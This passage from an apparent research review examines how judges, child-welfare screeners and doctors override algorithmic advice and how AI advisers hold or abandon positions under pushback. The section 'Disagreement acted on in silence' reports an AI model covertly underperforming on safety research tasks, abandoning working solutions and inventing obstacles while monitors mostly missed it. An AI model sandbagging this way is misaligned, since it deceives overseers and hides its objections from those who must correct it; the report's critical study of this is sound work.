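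The judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the software's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who question defendants and listen to lawyers might override more successfully.

### What the better judges did differently

The records were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. The second group may include some judges slightly worse than the algorithm, but the group's average misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's.

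Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked:

- The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whom court staff had flagged as a danger to others, which did predict it.
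- The weaker judges set money bail more often, without reliable information about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often required things like drug treatment or supervision.
- Sometimes a judge heard a case in which police had arrested another defendant for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

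Angelova and colleagues tested whether eight characteristics, including experience, political party and how often a judge overrode the algorithm, predicted which judges were in the better group. Only past work as a police officer did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. With eight tests and 62 judges, this result could easily be due to chance.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

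*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recounts a 2017 estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that letting an algorithm decide whom to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm only advises the judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the hearings at which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known risk score. The judge then either required cash bail or granted a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go without paying.

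Randomisation provides another way around selective labels, because researchers can compare a judge's mistakes with and without the score without knowing what any individual would have done under a different decision. Suppose a judge sees the score for one randomly chosen group of 1,000 defendants but not for another. Without the score, the judge grants 750 signature bonds, and police rearrest 150 of these people. With the score, the judge grants 700, and police rearrest 120. The score has therefore prevented 30 mistakes of one kind. The number who stayed out of trouble after a signature bond also fell, from 600 to 580. Since both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, the score must also have caused 20 mistakes of another kind, in which the judge required needless cash bail.

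In the real data, from 1,891 first arrests, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge granted a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
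| Score recommended a signature bond, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

As with the chest-pain software at the English hospital trust, decisions matched the advice almost as often without it.

Following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge required. This may not conflict with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, because the Wisconsin score was also stricter than the judge. In the first column, it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge required it for 25%. Some of the extra needless bail would therefore come from the score's lower threshold for recommending bail, even if it ranked defendants as well as the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

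The final report on the trial, Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), found that the score changed some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But the score had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that it predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If they are right, even a judge who made the best decision in every disagreement with the score would have prevented little crime.

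### Disagreeing about the goal

Suppose a score puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 25%, and the software recommends detention above 20%. One judge releases him because she thinks his recent move to his sister's home lowers his risk to 10%. Another accepts the 25% but also releases him, because he is unwilling to jail three people who would return to court in order to hold one who wouldn't. The court's records would show the same override for both, although the first judge disagrees with the forecast and the second disagrees about values, specifically how much a defendant's liberty is worth. A record of similar defendants could show whether the first judge is right about the risk.

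The Wisconsin results depend on this choice of values. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better than the score alone if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, they could not tell from the data which was better.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it easier to treat their overrides as forecasts. Judges can pursue several goals when sentencing, however. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Virginia risk score that would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had not systematically departed from it. Those judges may well have accepted that young offenders are more likely to reoffend and still thought that youth was a reason for mercy, so it would be a mistake to count each override as a failed prediction.

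Judges' own interests may also affect whether they follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Their forecasts or views on liberty are unlikely to have changed for just those weeks. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and suggests that the advice protected judges from blame if a release went wrong. Some of those judges may already have favoured release.

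### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in the Allegheny tool showed screeners the wrong score for some families, because the software retrieved zeros instead of the correct entries from county databases. De-Arteaga and colleagues later used this as a natural experiment, recalculating what the tool should have shown and comparing both scores with the screeners' decisions.

Screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed. Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

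The screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the county's records themselves, which still had the right information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer screeners, trained with the score from the start, might not do as well.

This method mostly avoids selective labels, because it compares decisions with the correctly calculated score instead of with what happened to the children. But even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a particular family, and recognising that is harder than catching a score based on faulty data, which is all the method shows screeners can do. Outcomes provide some evidence too. Among investigated families who scored 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others, but nobody knows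 what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

Requiring a supervisor's approval made overrides harder, but they were still common. Before the tool was introduced, screeners referred for investigation 58% of the families who would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they referred 71%. Screeners and their supervisors closed 34% of the cases that displayed the label without an investigation, and 43% when the label was a mistake. Screeners don't need a supervisor's approval to override a low score and investigate a family.

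### Overrides and race

Overrides can widen racial gaps. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Allegheny County, overrides by child-welfare screeners seem to have narrowed racial gaps. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk.

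| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Following the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ratio between the races would have been larger too. The gap under the screeners' decisions was close to the one that existed before, so they mainly prevented the tool from widening it.

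*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on another child-protection tool, found that giving workers the score narrowed a racial gap by reducing the excess of investigations among low-risk Black children, although the size of the effect was uncertain. The two findings are compatible if workers trust low scores more than high ones.

The accuracy of the Allegheny overrides is much less clear. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was right more often than screeners who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Both figures are also hard to interpret because the tool predicts whether the county will place a child in foster care, and an investigation can itself lead to that placement. Screeners may care more about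 whether a child is safe tonight, so the comparison may score them on something they were not trying to predict.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) still presents the tool as part of its screening. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it says the score estimates the likelihood of harm within two years. But Allegheny County DHS (2019) said the tool predicts foster care placement, which is a decision by the authorities and an imperfect measure of harm. A second version replaced the first in December 2018, so the studies of the fault and of racial gaps apply to a version that screeners no longer use.

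### What one person's overrides reveal

How well a judge overrides risk scores tends to stay consistent over time, which luck alone would not explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the misconduct rate among a judge's defendants was one percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the first half, it was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

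The 62 judges had an average of about 600 cases each, which was too few to rate most of them with confidence. Courts would therefore struggle to identify the best judges, let them override freely and restrict the rest. A doctor who has overridden an AI fifty times would be even harder to rate, because her record is far shorter and her patients didn't come to her at random.

The pattern of someone's overrides is more useful than their success rate. If a judge keeps jailing people with out-of-state addresses, the court can use every judge's cases to check whether such people miss more hearings. The reasons people give can help in the same way. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on a family's history and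 lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to fit it. An agency could test the complaint about history by checking whether families whose scores depend mostly on old records come to harm less often than other families with the same score.

When many people override in the same direction on the same kind of case, the software is more likely to be at fault than any of them. Allegheny's screeners kept investigating families whose scores were too low, apparently without realising that the tool was faulty. They saw only the final score, not the entries behind it, so each could tell that one family's score looked wrong, but not that the database was returning zeros. Someone reviewing all their overrides together might have found the fault sooner.

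## Tests of whether AI advisers hold, revise or hide their position

The risk scores used in courts and child protection stayed the same however strongly a judge or screener disagreed, but a chatbot answers again when a doctor objects to its advice. The second answer is useful only if it depends on the facts of the case and not on how strongly the doctor objects.

The earlier example of 100 cases shows why. The doctor and the AI disagree in 26 of them, and the AI is right in 18 of those. Suppose the doctor objects each time they disagree, and the AI then either keeps its answer or adopts hers.

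| When the doctor objects, the AI | Chance its first answer was right, if it holds | Chance its first answer was right, if it gives way | AI's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | – | 69% | 80 |
| Never gives way | 69% | – | 90 |
| Gives way in 20% of cases where it is right and 80% where it is wrong | 90% | 36% | 92.8 |

If an AI always gives way, or never does, the doctor learns nothing from its reply, and the chance that its first answer was right stays at 69%. She learns a lot from whether the third AI keeps its first answer. Its final score equals that of the independent tie-breaker in the earlier calculation.

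*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to shift towards the user's view without a good reason. The opposite fault, *stubbornness*, is keeping an answer despite a good reason to change it. Many tests measure only sycophancy. The multi-turn trials in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) and the tests in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) count only conversations in which the model's first answer was right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) has a separate index for each fault.

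### One objection to PE-TER

Suppose PE-TER, the imaginary system in the embolism case, could hold a conversation. It recommends a full dose of a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys, and Dr Parker objects.

- **Justified revision.** Dr Parker adds that this morning's test shows a sharp fall in the patient's kidney function. PE-TER switches to a different drug and explains that the first would now build up in the blood.
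- **Capitulation.** Dr Parker adds only that she is a senior physician and thinks the full dose is wrong. PE-TER apologises and recommends monitoring without drugs.
- **Stubborn refusal.** Dr Parker reports the new kidney result, and PE-TER repeats its original recommendation without taking the result into account.

PE-TER's capitulation might still lead to the best treatment, but Dr Parker can't count its agreement as support, because PE-TER would probably have agreed to any plan she proposed. Her seniority is some evidence that she is right, so PE-TER could reasonably become a little less confident. It would do better to keep its recommendation, give its reasons and ask what she has seen that isn't in the record.

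Real models can give up a correct position when a user disagrees. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient believes they have "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers made up. Gemma-3-27B, a small open model from Google, had ranked the correct diagnosis first but replaced it with the invented one within one turn.

### Apologies without concessions

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when a user disputes an answer. It sorts these challenges into six types, drawing on research into how people disagree in conversation.

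| Type of challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether it fits expert consensus | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
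| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is responsible | "That advice could cause real harm." |

The researchers wrote 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, each asking for a fact, an explanation or advice. Each of 14 models answered every question once and then faced each suitable type of challenge at three strengths, which produced 32,340 replies. Another AI model labelled four features of each reply: what happened to the original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the user socially, and what support it offered.

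Models kept the original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Keeping and softening are hard to tell apart, and two human experts labelling what happened to the claim agreed only 69% of the time. A safer summary is that models kept the claim in some form in about 83% of replies and abandoned or replaced it in about 17%.

The challenges contained no new information, and about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct. Dropping a factual claim was therefore usually a mistake. Requests for advice had no agreed answer, so a softened recommendation might have been an improvement.

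Models apologised in 33% of the replies but kept their claim in 59% of those. When they didn't apologise, they kept it only slightly more often, in 68% of replies. A doctor who reads "I apologise" therefore has to check whether the recommendation changed.

Models also often referred users to someone else, including in 57% of replies about health advice, where they typically suggested a doctor. This would be little help to a user who is a doctor.

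GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model from 2023 did so in about 40%. When users warned that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim unchanged 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 19.9 points more often. Since GPT-5.2 hardly ever abandoned a claim, it probably softened its advice in most cases where it did not keep the claim unchanged.

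### Managers with flawed instructions

A user can also build a mistake into the request instead of disputing the answer. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models business problems that each contained a flawed instruction from management. The first defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in a month. The second required half of the customers who bought bottles to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. The third told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

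| Model | 100 users | Bottles and tubes | Invented cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted | Challenged | Challenged |
| GPT-5.1 | Accepted | Noted the flaw but complied | Challenged |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The table has only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so it can't support a ranking of models. All four models also have newer successors. The first instruction is a weak test because a manager may set a modest first target, even if "broad market adoption" is an odd name for it. The other two are clearer tests because the second instruction is impossible and the third is dishonest.

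Ozturk Birim and colleagues also found that an AI's advice looked about equally practical whether or not the problem still contained ambiguities. A manager therefore can't tell from a clear action plan whether the model had to guess what she wanted.

### Physicians who push back

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured both faults using 308 medical questions with five possible answers. They told each model which answer a physician had chosen, and sometimes added an invented record of nine earlier patients. In the "perfect record" version, the physician had been right and the model wrong about all nine. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus are from 2026, while GPT-4o is from 2024 and mainly of historical interest.

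| Model | Physician's record | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not stated | 1.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Perfect | 11.1% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Not stated | 3.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Perfect | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 3.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | Perfect | 12.0% | 40.9% |

These models were hard to persuade when a physician gave only an answer, despite the paper's title. They rarely abandoned a correct answer, but when their own answer was wrong, they usually didn't adopt the physician's correct one. An answer alone from someone with an unknown record is weak evidence, so this resistance isn't necessarily stubbornness.

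A perfect record is much better evidence. If a model believed that it had been wrong all nine times and the physician had been right all nine times, then under Elga's rule it should nearly always defer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted that physician's answer in only 16.6% of disagreements. Deferring would be risky, however, because the models had no way to check the record and anyone could claim a perfect one.

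Claude Sonnet 5 also deferred more often to people of higher rank, adopting a specialist's answer in 14.4% of disagreements and a medical student's in 3.5%. When a medical student gave the correct answer, the model scored 4.2 points lower than when it was given no opinion. A junior doctor who has spotted something important could therefore have trouble correcting the model.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons on only one model, GPT-4o. A physician's message that stated neither reasons nor a rank led it to abandon 1.2% of its right answers and correct 19.6% of its wrong ones. Adding a plausible but false argument raised the share of right answers it abandoned to 31.2%, and adding a sound explanation raised the share of wrong answers it corrected to 93.5%.

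Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models can't reliably tell valid arguments from invented ones, but GPT-4o did tell them apart to some extent. On the *d*′ scale used earlier for people receiving advice, its ability to distinguish right from wrong corrections rose from about 1.4 without reasons to 2.0 with them. The reasons also made it far more willing to change its answer, so it accepted more wrong corrections and rejected fewer right ones.

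GPT-4o also gave way to groups. It changed 1.4% of its right answers when one physician named a wrong answer, and 22% when three physicians agreed on one. The 22% fell to 0.7% when the message also mentioned that current guidelines supported the model's original answer, a claim the model could not check either.

### Conformist and dogmatic models

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. After a model chose a diagnosis, a scripted clinician argued for either the correct diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

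The last column of the table applies each model's rates to the 26 disagreements in the 100-case example. The AI starts with a score of 90.

| Model | Right diagnoses abandoned | Wrong diagnoses left uncorrected | AI's final score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 0% | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 46% | 14% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 6% | 74% | 91.0 |
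| Qwen3 with reasoning | 7% | 88% | 89.8 |

Lopez and colleagues describe models like GPT-4o as conformist and models like Qwen3 with reasoning as dogmatic. GPT-4o's final score was almost the same as the doctor's, so asking it for a second answer would have added almost nothing. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made it better at resisting wrong arguments but much worse at accepting right ones.

Which fault does more harm depends on whether the doctor or the AI is right more often. If the doctor were right in 90 cases and the AI in 80, GPT-5 would score 91.9 without extended reasoning and 84.2 with the most reasoning. A hospital whose specialists are better than its AI would want a model that accepts corrections more readily.

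GPT-4o gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses in this study, compared with 31% when Zhu and colleagues supplied a false argument. The cases, wrong answers and wording all differed between the two studies, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. Giving reasons could also make a model less likely to yield. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 43% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician argued for the wrong one, but 74% when the clinician only asserted it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may have examined stated reasons critically but treated a bare assertion as expert judgment.

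A clinician can also influence an AI before any disagreement appears. When Lopez and colleagues showed the models a clinician's notes that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often, even though the models had been told to do their own analysis. A doctor who saw a matching list would think she had independent support, when the AI had partly copied her mistake.

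A simple, partial remedy is to add a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. Lopez and colleagues tried this with three models, and it recovered the lost accuracy without losing the benefit of good notes. They also recommend getting the AI's answer before sharing one's own, at least with conformist models. If the doctor also writes down her answer before seeing the AI's, neither can influence the other's first judgment.

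### Repeated pressure and newer models

A test's result can depend on how it counts changed answers. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, a model fails if it gives a wrong diagnosis at any point in the conversation, even if it later returns to the right one. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same challenge to GPT-4o for ten turns and measured both changes along the way and final answers. The model changed 22.7% of its right answers at some point after plain disagreement, compared with 16% when the physician named a wrong answer. Yet its final accuracy was slightly lower when the physician named a wrong answer (84.1%) than after plain disagreement (86.6%), because it tended to stay with the named answer. The final answer matters more to a doctor who acts at the end of a conversation.

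Researchers disagree about whether it helps to challenge a model without giving a reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges damaged right answers without correcting wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a model could correct itself after a challenge if it had room to reason before answering again. The first study used short factual questions, which give a model little to reason about if it doesn't know the answer. A diagnosis gives it more to re-examine, so a doctor might do better to ask the model to go through its reasoning again than to ask "Are you sure?"

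Extra reasoning may also make models more selective about which answers they change. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, and that step-by-step reasoning did more to keep them from abandoning right answers than wrong ones.

Rates for newer models come from an engineering benchmark, *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), in which a student submits a correct solution to a problem about the forces in a structure but insists that the solution is wrong.

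| Model | Wrongly agreed that the solution was wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.5% |

The best of these models resist pressure far better than older ones seemed to. According to Alnasser and colleagues, a 2023 study by Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a question like "Are you sure?" But the engineering models were judging a student's answer rather than defending their own, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

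Some of the errors also reflect gaps in engineering knowledge. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5% of the problems by itself, so it may have rejected some correct solutions because it couldn't tell they were correct. Sycophancy is clearest when a model can solve a problem but still rejects the student's correct solution.

### Friction in real conversations

Scripted challenges can't show how often real users object or what happens when they do. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. The paper found *friction*, which it defines as anything that slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of them.

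Friction includes vague requests, misunderstandings and tasks the model couldn't do, and most of it is not disagreement in the sense used here. In 42% of conversations with friction, the user left something unclear and the model misread it.

When users challenged the model's reasoning, Shao and colleagues classed 81.5% of the conversations as productive, meaning that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. The figure was 76.8% when users corrected a factual error, and lower when they reworded a request.

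These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the final answers were right. If a user challenged a correct answer and the model changed it, the conversation could look like a successful refinement. People may also challenge a model mainly when they know enough to spot a mistake, so challenging it might work less well for people who know less.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so an AI classifier labelled them. The researchers had tested each of the classifier's instructions on ten public conversations, revising the instructions until agreement with their own labels rose from 56% to 100%. Because they tuned the instructions on those examples, the perfect agreement is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the quarter of a million other conversations.

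### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should disagree. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and the document treats deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty. Claude can also carry out a request while stating its disagreement. If PE-TER followed this rule, it could help Dr Parker write a monitoring plan and still tell her that it would have chosen the drug.

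OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. This permits an objection, whereas Anthropic's rule against placating people comes closer to requiring one.

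Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic and Microsoft both leave the final decision to people. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions and not to undermine human oversight, but say this doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says. A model can therefore keep its opinion without trying to control the decision.

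Models may not always follow their developers' rules. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and Claude Sonnet 5's greater deference to specialists who gave no reasons may be an example.

### Disagreement acted on in silence

All of these tests assume that a model's disagreement appears in its replies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported a case in which it did not. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

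The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the problem.

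Covert underperformance also conflicts with Anthropic's rules for its own models. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through its actions. Presenting deliberately poor work as a real attempt does that.

An open objection is much more useful to the person in charge than a hidden one. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to build a new monitoring method, and the AI disapproves and quietly builds it badly. She may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop it, without knowing that the AI disagreed with her. If the AI had refused and explained why, she could have accepted its reason, given the work to someone else, done it herself or asked a colleague to settle the dispute.

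She would also find it hard to detect withheld effort from the results. At OpenAI's rates, the model fails on about 90% of items under one framing and 84% under the other, so a single failure is almost no evidence of withheld effort. She would need roughly 500 independent graded items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and a doctor with one patient cannot make such a comparison.

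## Surveys and mock juries on who should prevail and who is blamed

The person who makes a decision has to answer for it, whether an AI adviser holds its position or gives way. Patients and medical students mostly say that the doctor should prevail in a conflict with an AI. But mock jurors judge a doctor more harshly for missing something if an AI had pointed it out.

### Whose answer people say they want

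The most direct survey of patients dates from 2020. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) questioned 229 people due to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Cologne between February and May that year. If a doctor and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% wanted to follow the doctor and 2.6% the AI. Another 24.5% were undecided, and the rest did not answer. The abstract reports 96.2% support for the doctor, but that figure excludes everyone who did not pick a side.

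These patients rated AI above doctors at planning treatment according to the latest science. Yet when Lennartz and colleagues asked about a disagreement between the two over treatment, 146 of the 229 patients chose the doctor and eight chose the AI. Patients were also less willing to accept AI for more severe diseases.

*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 844 students in Munich in October 2019. One question described a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagreeing about treatment. Of those who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should be followed, 8.4% that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% that the patient should choose. The shares total more than 100% because students rated each option separately. The students were in their first days of medical school,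 so their answers are weak evidence of what experienced doctors think.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a newer one, *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, most patients used AI regularly but still had more confidence in doctors than in language models. General confidence doesn't show who patients think should prevail in a particular dispute, so it is unclear whether the 2020 figures still hold.

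None of these people had to act on their answers, and they might choose differently in a real dispute.

### How disagreement makes a doctor look

A disagreement can also affect what other people think of the doctor. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) summarises an experiment in which participants had a stress-management session with a "doctor" simulated by a language model. Participants saw the doctor as lazier and more uncertain when an AI disagreed with it. Real patients might react differently to a human doctor they know, especially over a serious illness. But if they react the same way, doctors have a reason not to mention disagreements that patients ought to hear about.

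Disagreement between colleagues may become harder too. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. Participants expected that as AI becomes more agreeable, a colleague's disagreement might start to feel rude. This is a prediction by people at one technology company, not an observed change. If this happened in hospitals, it would weaken any procedure that relies on a second doctor being willing to contradict the first.

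### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran the main experiment on blame, published in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in one of two invented lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with cancer died.

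Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or detected it, and some jurors were told the AI's error rate. Each juror answered one yes-or-no question, quoted in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

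| Brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses things | 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had detected the cancer, again more than when it had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the verdicts changed because of what jurors knew about the AI. With only about 130 jurors for each version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the increase to 72.9% is much harder to attribute to chance.

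Some of this extra blame may be fair, because a radiologist who has been told that a scan looks abnormal has more reason to examine it carefully. But jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing something once they can see it themselves. Jurors may find it even harder to believe that a careful person could have missed an abnormality when an AI had marked it.

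Jurors also never see the alerts that the radiologist was right to reject. In the German third-reader study, about one in 100 AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who rejected all such flags would usually be right, but only a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit.

An error rate gives jurors some idea of those other cases. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that fewer jurors blamed the radiologist for contradicting the AI when they knew its error rate. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". But the effect should depend on the rate. If an AI's objections were right nine times out of ten, as they were in the study of ear specialists, telling jurors so could make an override look worse.

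### The effect of a second look

The same research group then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the blame by reading the scan twice. In the experiment, reported in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read one of two versions of a brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and found no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time.

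Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. The 75% is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which makes that result more believable. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI, which suggests that the second look removed most or all of the extra blame, though comparing separate experiments is less certain.

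The radiologist who looked twice had also formed an opinion without the AI, so it is unclear which of the two jurors gave credit for. The second look did not help this patient, but it might help others if radiologists use it to reconsider. A radiologist who glances at the scan again only because it will look good in court would get some legal protection without making anyone safer. Even a quick second look takes time, and saving time is one reason hospitals buy these systems.

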